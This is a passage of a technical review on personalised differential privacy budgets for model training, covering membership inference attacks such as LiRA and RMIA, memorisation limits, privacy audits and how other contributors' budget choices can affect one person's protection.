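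Across several training runs, as within a single run, Gaussian noise makes the total privacy loss grow more slowly than the number of releases. Bobocea and Smith measure this loss with a number μ, similar to epsilon, and the total for several runs is √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). Four runs with the same μ therefore have a total of 2μ.

A company can also save budget by starting from the previous model and training only on new text. The previous model was already trained with differential privacy, so people whose text is not in the new run use no more of their budget. Someone who supplies new text every year still uses some of their budget each year.

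### What if someone lowers their budget or withdraws?

A contributor can lower their limit only to what they have already spent. If they have used 3 of a budget of 4 and lower the limit to 2, the company can stop using their data, but it cannot undo the privacy loss from a model it has released.

Budget changes during a run cause a similar problem, because most of the privacy loss comes early. With small budgets, epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a contributor has used about 70% of their epsilon halfway through. If they cut their budget by a fifth at that point, the trainer can keep using their data at a lower rate, but if they cut it by half, their privacy loss already exceeds the new limit and the trainer would have to discard the run or restart from an earlier point.

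A contributor who withdraws has an epsilon of zero for future models only if the company trains those models without the person's data and does not build them from the old model. New versions built from the old model, and fine-tuned copies of it, keep the old cap on epsilon.

How much this matters depends on the epsilon. At 0.1, the person's data could have changed the model only slightly at most, so retraining would gain them almost nothing. At 8, the data could have changed the chance of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000, and only retraining without it would ensure that its influence was removed.

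### Many small contributors or a few large ones?

Personal budgets work best when there are many contributors and none of them supplies much of the data. Suppose one publisher supplies 5% of the text and a million people supply the rest. If contributor-level training samples everyone equally, the publisher has about one millionth of the total influence instead of 5%, and a strict budget reduces that share further.

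A better training method could not remove this limit, because epsilon applies to the publisher's whole archive. A model with a strict cap on the archive could not reliably recall a fact found only there, just as VaultGemma cannot reliably recall a fact found in only one sequence. With an epsilon of 1, training on the archive could make a correct answer at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without the archive. If the same text came from thousands of people with an epsilon of 1 each, the model could learn whatever they had in common, because each additional person who mentions a fact loosens the cap on learning it.

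For a large publisher, a strict budget is therefore close to opting out. The publisher could instead accept a guarantee for each document or each author. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that trainers can apply the same methods to individual users, groups or whole organisations. A guarantee for each author would protect individual journalists, but the model could still learn a great deal from the archive as a whole.

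The same tension exists among individuals. The typical sender in the Enron data has 2 emails, but one has 5,049, and a limit of ten emails per person would keep only 0.2% of that sender's. Yet *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* finds that people who contribute a lot of text are among the easiest for an attacker to detect, so the limit removes the most text from some of the people who most need its protection.

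### Which stage suits personal budgets best?

Fine-tuning in a data centre suits personal budgets best. The data often comes from patients, customers or account holders whom the organisation can identify and whose budgets it can record. The trainer can also sample each person at a chosen rate and pack each person's text separately. Ganesh and Charles also focus on fine-tuning, because training a whole model privately may cost too much and because sensitive, specialised data is more likely to be needed at this stage. However, the budgets would not cover what the base model had already learned.

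Pretraining is least suited to personal budgets because much of the text has no identifiable contributor, copies are common, and a few large sources may supply much of the data. Federated training has a natural privacy unit, since each device usually belongs to one person, but the trainer has less control over who takes part and when.

Contributor-level privacy is nevertheless already in commercial use in federated training. Charles and colleagues cite the language models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, as a deployed system with a formal guarantee for each user. Personal budgets are less advanced. Google's description of its on-device design does not mention letting users choose an epsilon, and Boenisch, Lange, Tian and their colleagues report experiments with personal budgets, not deployments.

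## How far does a chosen epsilon limit membership inference and memorisation?

A contributor's epsilon limits the success of any attack that tries to learn from that contributor's own data. For membership inference, an epsilon of 1 or 2 guarantees meaningful protection and an epsilon of 8 guarantees almost none, although attacks on real models succeed much less than these guarantees allow. A given epsilon protects a long random secret far better than it hides membership, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a secret by chance. Epsilon does not limit what a model reveals about a contributor from other people's data.

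### How accurate can membership inference be?

Suppose an attacker studies a trained model and then declares that a contributor's record either was or was not in the training data. Let S be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to declare "member". If the record was used, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If the record was not used, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Differential privacy limits the change in probability for every set of outputs, including S, so for a contributor with a budget of ε,

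TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same rule applies to the models that would lead the attacker to declare "not a member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

If the record is equally likely to have been used or not, adding these two inequalities and rearranging shows that the attacker is right at most

(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

of the time. In *PACZero*, Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent formula and get 88.1% for an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001. When delta is zero, the formula gives the same limit as Chaudhuri and Courtade's, and it also limits how certain an attacker who starts from even odds can become after seeing any one model.

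| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 100 | Most correct guesses from even odds, one Gaussian release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 51% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 64% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.5% | 84% |

The third column matters when few of the people who interest an attacker took part. At an epsilon of 2, an attacker who initially gives someone a 1% chance of being in a clinic's training set can raise that to at most 6.9%. At an epsilon of 8, the attacker could become almost certain that the person was in it.

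The last column shows the limit for a single result released with Gaussian noise that meets the stated epsilon at a delta of 0.00001. It is much lower because epsilon has to cover very rare outcomes. With Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 8, the average privacy loss is only about 1.4, and a loss near 8 almost never occurs. DP-SGD combines many Gaussian releases with random sampling, so its exact limits differ, but a privacy accountant can calculate them. Publishing only epsilon and delta therefore makes the protection look weaker than it is.

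### Why do real attacks achieve less?

Even the Gaussian figures assume an unusually powerful attacker. The privacy proof for DP-SGD allows the attacker to see the noisy gradient at every step and know all the other training records. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither the gradients nor those records.

The proof also assumes that the target's gradient always has the maximum length. *Beyond Membership* (2025) came closest to the theoretical limit by inserting artificial gradients that stayed the same throughout training and were about as long as the clip norm. Lower sampling rates made even these harder to detect. The gradients of real examples change direction and shrink as the model learns, so they are harder to detect than the artificial ones.

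However, a contributor cannot rely on this gap. An unusual record may have large gradients throughout training, and attacks may improve after the model's release, when the trainer can no longer add noise.

### How does the LiRA attack work?

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is one of the strongest known methods of membership inference. It compares the target model with many shadow models, which the attacker trains in the same way on similar data:

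1. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it.
2. The attacker measures each shadow model's error on the record and fits one bell curve to the errors of the models that used it and another to the errors of the models that did not.
3. The attacker measures the target model's error on the record and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
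4. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member.

Suppose the average error is 1.0 with the record and 2.0 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target model's error is 1.2, the with-record curve is about 3.3 times as high as the other at that value, so an attacker who started from even odds would be 77% sure that the record was used. Differential privacy pushes the curves together. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.0, the same observation would make the attacker only 57% sure.

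*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that LiRA works particularly well on rare or unusual records but usually needs dozens of shadow models. Training that many is too expensive for most attackers when the target is a large model. A newer attack, RMIA, needs far fewer because it also compares the record with many other examples.

LiRA's success also depends on how common members are among the candidates. Suppose an attack detects 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, about 91% of the people it flags are members. If one candidate in 100 is a member, that falls to about 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness, partly for this reason and partly because it had tested models that fitted their training data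 too closely. The attack was still useful for ranking records by risk.

### Do smaller personal budgets leak less in practice?

Boenisch and colleagues used LiRA to test whether personal budgets make a measurable difference. They trained a target model on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with Sample, their method of using data with stricter budgets less often. Half the images had an epsilon of 10 and the other half had an epsilon of 20. They also trained 512 shadow models on different sets of 25,000 images.

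The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.537 for images with an epsilon of 10 and 0.581 for images with an epsilon of 20. The difference between the groups' scores was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

The stricter budget therefore gave better protection in practice, and both groups leaked far less than their budgets allowed. Even a uniform epsilon of 0.4 would permit an AUC of 0.581. But an average over 12,500 images can be low even if a few of them are easy to detect. The budgets were also several times larger than the budgets of 1, 2 and 3 used in most of the accuracy experiments. At those smaller budgets, the differences in leakage may be too small to measure.

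The images with an epsilon of 10 were also harder to detect in this model than in one trained only on them with standard DP-SGD. The risk to the other images stayed about the same.

### Can attackers detect training data in a language model?

Until 2025, nobody had run an attack as strong as LiRA on language models trained at a realistic scale. Weaker attacks had done well in tests, but many of those tests compared training text with newer text that the model could not have seen, so an attack could succeed just by recognising the newer text from its wording.

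In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly splitting one collection of web pages into members and non-members. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, all without differential privacy, and used 128 shadow models for each attack. When a model was trained on each text once, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC was always below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

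Repetition made the attack more effective. Training a model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The AUC was 0.797 against a larger model after ten passes through the data. Longer texts and texts used late in training also tended to be easier to detect.

Many of the attack's classifications of individual texts were unstable. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a text from "member" to "non-member". An attacker with one target model therefore can't be sure of the result for most texts, even if the attack beats guessing on average.

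These models had no formal privacy protection, so a low AUC on a private model does not by itself show that the noise provided the protection. Fine-tuning is much riskier because it uses smaller datasets and often makes several passes over them. Attacks on models fine-tuned without privacy can be almost perfect.

### Privately adapted language models

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. Their main experiments adapted Pythia 1B, whose training data is publicly known, in four ways: updating all its parameters, updating only the last layer, and training either of two kinds of small added components. They attacked each adapted model with RMIA, using a shadow model adapted from the same base on other examples from the same private collection. They also tried a weaker attack that compares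 the adapted model's error with the base model's.

The table shows the average AUC across the four methods. "Familiar" data resembles the text that Pythia was originally trained on. "Unfamiliar" data consists of chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles.

| Epsilon | Familiar data, RMIA | Familiar data, weaker attack | Unfamiliar data, RMIA | Unfamiliar data, weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
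| No privacy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

At an epsilon of 8, the weaker attack detected almost no leakage on the unfamiliar data, but RMIA found substantial leakage in the same models. RMIA needed a good shadow model, however, and attackers who had to use other models for comparison did little better than guessing at this epsilon.

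The RMIA figures at an epsilon of 0.1 are too high for the guarantee. The AUC compares a member with a non-member, and swapping their roles takes one removal and one addition, so the guarantee caps the AUC at e^0.2/(1 + e^0.2), or about 0.55. The benchmark reports averages of 0.61 and 0.64, and 0.80 for one method on computer code. That method's AUC was slightly lower at an epsilon of 8, at 0.78, which is also hard to explain if RMIA was measuring only privacy loss.

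The benchmark reports the best result from a search over attack settings, which would inflate the AUC, though probably not by this much. The test may also have given the attack extra clues about membership, or the training may not have met its stated epsilon. Marek and colleagues recommend an epsilon below 0.1 for practical protection, but these figures only weakly support that limit. The difference between the two attacks is more informative, though the same problem may have inflated the RMIA results at an epsilon of 8.

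In the benchmark, private data resembling the base model's original training text leaked about as much as data that was in that text. Small adapters called LoRA were generally the hardest to attack, so contributors with the same epsilon can face different practical risks depending on how the trainer adapts the model.

### Why does a failed attack not prove safety?

Because epsilon limits how well membership inference can work, a privacy audit can use an attack's results to calculate a lower bound on epsilon. If an attack detects 20% of members with a false positive rate of 1%, the true epsilon must be at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3, ignoring delta and sampling error. This result would show that a claimed epsilon of 1 is false. But an attack that does no better than guessing gives a lower bound of zero, which is consistent with any epsilon.

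Auditors often insert canaries, artificial records designed to be easy to detect, and test whether the attack can tell them from similar records left out of training. The result depends heavily on the design of the canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used optimisation to design canaries for image models trained with DP-SGD. With one auditing procedure, these raised the measured lower bound on epsilon to several times the bound obtained with earlier canaries. The improvement was less consistent at an epsilon of 1, where the noise hid most of the signal.

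In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) show how an audit can miss leakage in a language model. They created canaries by asking a model to write plausible office emails with more randomness in its word choices. These emails were strange enough to stand out but similar enough to ordinary text for a small adapter to learn. They put 3,000 canaries into the Enron email collection, kept another 3,000 out, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models.

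One test used DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of only 1/256, which adds far too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee. Each canary appeared once. Only the new canaries leaked enough for an attacker to detect 75% of them with a false positive rate of 25%. Random tokens, rare word pairs, invented personal details and real emails all leaked less, so an auditor using any of these instead would have missed this leakage.

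The test also shows why measured leakage can be far below the formal limit. Even this tiny amount of noise greatly reduced the attack's success. But the noise doesn't guarantee a contributor protection against better attacks, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend using formal methods such as DP-SGD alongside audits.

Releasing only text generated by a model does not remove the risk. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model without differential privacy on data that contained each canary ten times, then used it to generate 100,000 emails. They trained a second model on those emails and attacked the second model. The attack identified many canaries and reconstructed parts of some, although it was weaker than an attack on the original model. If the original model had been trained with differential privacy, the same epsilon would have applied to the generated emails, because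 generating them is post-processing.

Audits usually require new training runs with canaries, which is impractical for a large model that already exists. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) propose using the many random strings already found in web pages and computer code, such as shortened web addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. These strings have known formats, so an auditor can generate any number of new ones in the same format and check whether the model gives a higher probability to the original. A model that was not trained on the original would do so only by chance.

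Many such strings together can reveal whether a whole collection was in the training data, even if each one gives only a faint signal. Rossi and colleagues identified collections used to train two families of open models, with no false positives. A contributor who supplies a large archive of code may therefore be easy to detect even if the individual files are not. This is another reason for a personal budget to cover everything they supply.

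### One limit for several kinds of attack

Membership is often not what an attacker wants to know. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) apply one bound to three other attacks:

- Re-identification, which they model as finding a description that singles out the target's record.
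- Attribute inference, which means guessing an unknown characteristic, such as a diagnosis.
- Reconstruction, which means producing a sufficiently close copy of the record.

They assume that the attacker knows every other record and has some prior knowledge about the target. Let b be the attacker's best chance of success without the model. A model trained without the target's record could not improve on b, and differential privacy limits how much adding the record can change that. In terms of epsilon and delta, the chance of success with the model is at most the smaller of

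e^ε · b + δ and 1 − e^−ε · (1 − δ − b).

The argument adds or removes only the target's record, so with personal budgets each contributor's own epsilon applies.

At an epsilon of 2, an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a rare diagnosis could raise that chance to at most about 7 in 10,000. If two diagnoses are equally likely, the attacker's chance could rise from 50% to 93%. The same budget therefore protects rare characteristics much better than common ones.

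An attacker who already knows that someone took part may also learn more than the limit on membership inference suggests. At an epsilon of 1, the attacker can correctly guess whether a record was used at most 73% of the time, but may correctly guess which of two equally likely values it contains up to 82% of the time. *Beyond Membership* found evidence of this difference in audits. On models trained from scratch on shopping records, the measured leakage exceeded the epsilon calculated for adding or removing a record. This does not break the guarantee, because the limit for changing a record's contents can be up to twice that epsilon.

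Kulynych and colleagues get tighter limits by using the mechanism's full range of possible error rates instead of a single epsilon and delta. The 2020 US Census released state-level data with an epsilon of 10.6. Under a standard analysis, this could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case, but the new bound is 52 points. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the increase is below 0.001 points.

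A trainer can use the tighter limit to add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews while limiting the increase in a reconstruction attack's success to 15 percentage points. The noise required by an older method of calculating the risk reduced accuracy to 52%. The new calculation allowed 70% accuracy for the same stated risk.

This suggests that a service could let contributors choose a maximum risk instead of an epsilon. But the risk figures depend on the assumed starting point, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an unrealistically low one would make a release look safer than it is. For example, a hospital that calculates the risk for a disease affecting 1 in 10,000 patients should not use the same figure to reassure patients about a condition that affects half of them.

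### How much does epsilon limit memorisation?

Suppose a contributor's record contains a long random password, and a model trained without that record would have a one in a billion chance of producing it in response to a certain prompt. If p is that chance, the chance with the record is at most

e^ε · p + δ.

At an epsilon of 2, the first term is about 7.4 in a billion. With VaultGemma's very small delta added, the chance is at most about 7.5 in a billion.

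| Epsilon | Highest chance of producing the password, ignoring delta |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a billion |
| 2 | 7.4 in a billion |
| 8 | 3 in a million |
| 20 | 49% |

An epsilon of 8 gives almost no formal protection against membership inference, but it still makes a long random secret very hard to extract. A contributor who only worries about the model repeating a password could reasonably choose a larger budget than one who wants to hide that they took part.

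Delta matters more here than for membership. With a delta of 0.00001, the formula allows a chance of about 1 in 100,000 at an epsilon of 2, more than a thousand times the 7.4 in a billion from epsilon alone. For a single Gaussian release with the same epsilon and delta, the exact limit is much lower, at about 19 in a billion. The trainer has to calculate that limit separately, because it does not follow from the published epsilon and delta.

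The bound is also weaker for secrets that are easier to guess. A random four-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing by luck. The upper limit on the chance of it appearing is about 7 in 10,000 at an epsilon of 2, but about 30% at an epsilon of 8.

Attackers can also query a model many times. This uses no more of the privacy budget, but a million attempts could raise the chance of producing the password by luck to about 0.1%. At an epsilon of 2, the chance for a model trained on the password is then at most about 0.7%.

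Membership inference and extraction do not always succeed on the same texts. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members in one non-private model, and 713 of them were members. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50. Even for the most vulnerable member, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to detect that someone contributed without being able to recover what they wrote.

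### What did VaultGemma's memorisation test find?

*VaultGemma* reports a test on about 1 million text samples from the model's training data, spread evenly across its sources. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared its continuation with the next 50, counting both exact matches and continuations that differed by no more than 10%. They found no memorised text of either kind. All the earlier Gemma models in the comparison, which were trained without differential privacy, had memorised a detectable amount.

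This is good evidence that private training greatly reduces word-for-word copying. Gemma 2 is an especially useful comparison because its training was very similar to the private model's, apart from privacy.

If the million samples had been drawn at random, finding no memorised sequences among them would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was at most about 3 in a million. VaultGemma's roughly 13 billion sequences could still include up to about 39,000 memorised ones.

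The test could also miss other kinds of memorisation. A model might reproduce a phone number but fail the test because it gets too much of the surrounding text wrong. It can also learn a private fact and state it in different words. It might produce a passage only after a different prompt or on a later attempt. Hayes and colleagues note that tests which record only success or failure on one attempt underestimate what an attacker can extract with many.

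For text that appears in only one training sequence, the formal guarantee makes a 50-token match extremely unlikely unless the text is predictable. The test is more informative about text that appears many times, because the combined epsilon is then too large to give a strong guarantee. A sample chosen to include heavily repeated personal information would be a harder test.

### What does no personal budget cover?

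A contributor's personal budget covers only the data that the trainer attributes to them. Suppose a woman with an epsilon of 0.1 never mentions her illness in her messages, but 20 colleagues each mention it in theirs. If each colleague has an epsilon of 1, their messages together can multiply the probability that the model reveals the illness by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Her budget does not lower that limit, so her protection depends partly on the budgets her colleagues choose.

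The same goes for copies that other people supply. If 50 people repost a private letter, the model may memorise it even if the writer opted out.

Budgets for fine-tuning also leave the base model's original training text exposed. Marek and colleagues counted how many samples of this text models could still reproduce exactly after private adaptation. With three of the four adaptation methods, the count often remained above 460. The fourth, which trains a set of artificial inputs placed before the user's text, reduced it only to about 430 at an epsilon of 0.1.

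A budget also does not prevent inferences from general patterns, as with the smoker in Dwork and colleagues' example. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record can use the patient's age, habits and symptoms to predict with 80% accuracy whether they have a disease. If the patient contributes their record with an epsilon of 0.1, an attacker using the model can be right at most about 82% of the time. The budget limits the increase to about two percentage points but does not reduce the original 80%.

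## Can other people's choices weaken a contributor's protection?

Other people's budgets cannot raise the epsilon and delta that a trainer promised a contributor. But if the trainer uses Sample, which draws data from contributors with strict budgets less often, other people's budgets can make attacks on that contributor more successful within the promised limits. Scale, which instead clips those contributors' gradients more tightly, mostly avoids this. Budgets also affect how useful the result is. People who share data in return for a better estimate have a reason to choose stricter budgets than would be best for the group.

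### How can the same epsilon give different protection?

A mechanism with an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 0.00001 also meets the definition at many other pairs of values, such as a larger epsilon with a smaller delta. The privacy profile is the curve that gives the smallest valid delta for each epsilon. A published epsilon and delta are only one point on this curve, and two mechanisms that share that point can differ everywhere else.

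Suppose a trainer releases one noisy sum, which a contributor's record can change by at most 1. The trainer can either include the record with certainty and add a lot of Gaussian noise, or include it with 1% probability and add much less noise.

| | Record always included | Record included 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 3.73 | 0.67 |
| Epsilon at a delta of 0.00001 | 1 | 1 |
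| Epsilon at a delta of one in a billion | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Attacker's greatest advantage | 0.107 | 0.005 |

The advantage is the largest gap between true positive rate and false positive rate that any membership inference attack can achieve. An attacker who starts from even odds guesses correctly at most (1 + advantage)/2 of the time. This is about 55% if the trainer always includes the record and barely above 50% if the trainer rarely includes it.

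A record that is always in the sum always leaves a faint trace, while one that is rarely included usually leaves none. But when the rarely included record is in the sum, the noise hardly hides it. These rare cases explain the larger epsilon at the smaller delta. Although both releases have the same published guarantee, neither is safer against every attack.

The difference also matters for attacks that try to rebuild a training record. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) found that two algorithms with the same epsilon can resist such attacks to different degrees. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) compared DP-SGD settings that all had an epsilon of 4 at a delta of 0.00001. As the sampling rate and the noise rose together, the upper limit on an attacker's reconstruction success rose by about 15%.

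### What happens under Sample?

Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, showed that Sample can shift a contributor from one such setting to another while their epsilon stays the same. The trainer fixes the average batch size in advance. If many people choose strict budgets, the program draws their data less often and must draw everyone else's more often to fill the batches. It also adds more noise than if they had chosen looser budgets.

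When other people choose stricter budgets, a contributor who has not changed their own appears in more batches, each with more noise. The two changes cancel out at the promised epsilon and delta but not at other points on the privacy curve, and the attacker's advantage rises. If other people choose looser budgets, the attacker's advantage falls.

Kaiser and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a typical small training run, with 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data. For a contributor with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻¹², an attacker's greatest possible advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on how many other people had a different budget and what it was. An attacker starting from even odds could therefore be right at most 57.5% of the time in the best case and 70% in the worst. Both figures are far below the 99.97% that an epsilon of 8 allows,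 so the trainer has met the guarantee even though other people's budgets greatly affect the contributor's risk.

Contributors with looser budgets than most are the most exposed. If everyone chooses the same budget, Sample is identical to ordinary DP-SGD. When most others choose looser budgets, a strict contributor's data appears in fewer batches than it would if everyone chose the strict budget, which lowers the attacker's advantage. This fits the LiRA test by Boenisch and colleagues, in which images with stricter budgets were harder to detect under Sample than in a model trained only on those images. A lenient contributor among strict ones appears in more batches and faces a higher risk than in an ordinary run at the same epsilon.

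A small epsilon limits how much other people's choices can weaken a contributor's protection. At an epsilon of 0.1, an attacker's advantage cannot exceed about 0.05, whatever other people choose.

The shared noise multiplier, like the fixed batch size, makes contributors depend on one another whenever the trainer derives it from their budgets. If the trainer bases it on the strictest or the loosest budget, a single person with an extreme budget of that kind can change everyone's curve. A trainer who fixed the noise before seeing any budgets would avoid this, but could no longer control the batch size.

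Opt-outs can have a similar effect in ordinary DP-SGD, without personal budgets. If many people leave a run and the trainer keeps the same batch size, the remaining people also appear in more batches. Personal budgets make the way one person's protection depends on other people's choices more complicated.

### Did attacks become more successful?

Kaiser and colleagues tested the prediction with LiRA, using 512 shadow models for each setting. They randomly split each dataset into a strict group and a lenient group, and varied the strict group's share from 20% to 80%. They measured each record's risk with a privacy score. This score is the distance between the averages of LiRA's two bell curves, divided by the sum of the curves' standard deviations. If the curves are equally wide, a score of 0.1 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.08, and a score of 0.5 to about 0.38.

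The ten tests covered two sets of credit records, spoken letters, CIFAR-10, four sets of medical images and two versions of MNIST. In nine of them, scores in both groups rose as the strict group grew, and the trend was highly significant (p ≤ 0.001). (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but it conflicts with the theory and with the paper's own summary of the results.)

The exception was the full MNIST dataset, with budgets of 4 and 16, where neither group showed a significant trend. The trend appeared in a reduced version with four of the ten digits and 1,000 images of each. But that test also used looser budgets, with epsilons of 16 and 50, so it does not show whether the smaller dataset or the looser budgets made the difference.

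The same tests with Scale give the best evidence that sampling is responsible. Under Scale, the noise relative to a contributor's clip norm is the same as in an ordinary run at their epsilon, so other people's budgets should not change the curve. A trend remained, but it was about ten times weaker. Kaiser and colleagues think it arises because the model learns differently when clip norms vary.

Kaiser and colleagues deliberately made the effect easy to see by setting delta to 10⁻¹², which gives the curves more room to diverge. In one comparison of settings with roughly similar protection, the advantage varied by 0.16 at that delta but by only 0.07 at a delta of 0.001. A very small delta can be realistic, since VaultGemma's was about 10⁻¹⁰. However, the experiments used small networks, none of them language models, and most budgets were 4 or above. Nobody has shown how large the effect would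 be in a private fine-tuning run with budgets between 0.1 and 3.

### Can someone exploit this deliberately?

Kaiser and colleagues describe two ways to deliberately raise a chosen person's risk. Because a budget is only an upper limit, a dishonest trainer could use all of the target's budget but only part of everyone else's. No contributor's epsilon would exceed the agreed limit, so an auditor who checked only those limits would find nothing wrong.

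A group of contributors could get a similar result without the trainer's help by agreeing to choose very strict budgets. This is most plausible in federated learning between a few organisations. If five hospitals hold equal amounts of data and four of them collude, they control 80% of the budgets.

Neither approach reveals anything by itself, but each makes a later attack on the finished model more likely to succeed. A trainer who already holds the target's raw data would have little reason to do this, so the first threat matters mainly when the trainer cannot see the data or wants the published model to expose someone to others. Colluders would also get a less accurate model. On the spoken letters, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.2% as the strict group's share rose from 20% to 80%, although on CIFAR-10 it fell by only about two points.

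Kaiser and colleagues tested the dishonest-trainer version on credit card records. They kept the target's epsilon at 32 and lowered everyone else's from 32 to 16, 8 and 4. They did this for 1,000 targets, training 64 shadow models for each target at each setting, or 256,000 models in total. The privacy score rose for 62% of the targets, sometimes by as much as 0.5. Many of the others were hard to detect at any setting.

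The 62% is the share of records whose measured risk increased, not the share that an attacker identified. Some of the smaller increases may be due to chance. If half of the 64 models included the target, a record that leaked nothing would typically score about 0.1 from random variation alone. The largest increases are well above that. The test also gave the attacker control of every budget except the target's. Kaiser and colleagues did not run the collusion attack separately, but expect its effect to grow with the colluders' share of the data.

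### How can a trainer limit the extra risk?

The simplest solution is to use Scale. A trainer would usually lose little accuracy, since Scale did about as well as Sample in tests by Boenisch and colleagues. Thresholding, which Cyffers and Ziani favour, also gives the same curve to everyone who remains, but that curve still depends on how many people the trainer drops.

For trainers who prefer Sample, Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to each contributor's guarantee. It uses a measure from Kaissis and colleagues called the Δ-divergence, which compares two mechanisms as follows:

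1. Take an attacker who starts with some belief about how likely it is that the record was used.
2. Find the lowest overall error rate that this attacker could achieve against each mechanism.
3. Repeat this for every possible starting belief. The divergence is the largest amount by which the error rate is lower against the second mechanism than against the first.

The proposed guarantee compares the personalised run with an ordinary run in which everyone has this contributor's epsilon and delta. If the divergence between the two runs is capped at 0.05, the attacker's error rate can differ between them by at most five percentage points, and the attacker's advantage by up to twice the cap, or 0.10. At an epsilon of 8, the extreme cases have advantages of 0.15 and 0.4, so the divergence between them must be at least 0.125.

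A trainer can calculate the divergence quickly before training starts. If it exceeds the cap, the trainer can switch to Scale or add public records with chosen budgets to change the mix.

The cap limits a contributor's risk only relative to an ordinary run, so the contributor would also need to know that run's settings. Kaissis and colleagues found divergences of up to 0.12 between ordinary DP-SGD settings that all had an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001. The highest risks came with large sampling rates and many steps, which trainers often choose because they improve accuracy. The proposed cap also applies in both directions, so it could rule out a run that protects the contributor much better than the ordinary one, even though a contributor only needs a limit on increases in risk.

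### Publishing the whole curve

Another option is to describe the full curve instead of one point. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proposes summarising the curve with a single number, μ. A mechanism meets the guarantee if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether a single random number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1.

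| μ | Approximate epsilon at a delta of 0.00001 | Greatest advantage | Most members an attack can detect with a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.38 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.68 | 37% |

Values of μ can be compared between models, but epsilons can be compared only at the same delta. With Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 8 at a delta of one in a billion gives stronger protection than an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 0.00001. μ can also be much more informative. For one image model with an epsilon of 8, epsilon and delta alone would allow an attack with a 10% false positive rate to detect 99.95% of members, while the full curve limits it to 61%.

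Contributors could in principle set a personal μ instead of a personal epsilon. The trainer would then choose sampling rates that keep each person's entire curve within their limit. Other people's budgets could still change the curve, but could not push it past that limit.

The single number μ does not describe every training run well. Gomez and colleagues found it very accurate for DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614, so a trainer with similar settings should check the fit. When the fit is poor, the stated protection is weaker than the actual protection. Gomez and colleagues suggest publishing a table of the privacy curve in that case. Kaiser and colleagues note that contributors may find a whole curve even harder to interpret than an epsilon.

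### What do people choose when they share in the benefits?

The privacy tests above use assigned budgets. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, ask what budgets people would choose if they wanted both privacy and an accurate result. In their mathematical model, each person holds one number and can join a group that estimates the population average. Members add Laplace noise to their own number before sharing it, and only members see the estimate. People who stay out must estimate the average from their own number alone.

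In a group of k people, a member with budget εᵢ bears a total cost of

σ²/k + (2/k²) · Σⱼ 1/εⱼ² + cᵢ · k^α · εᵢ.

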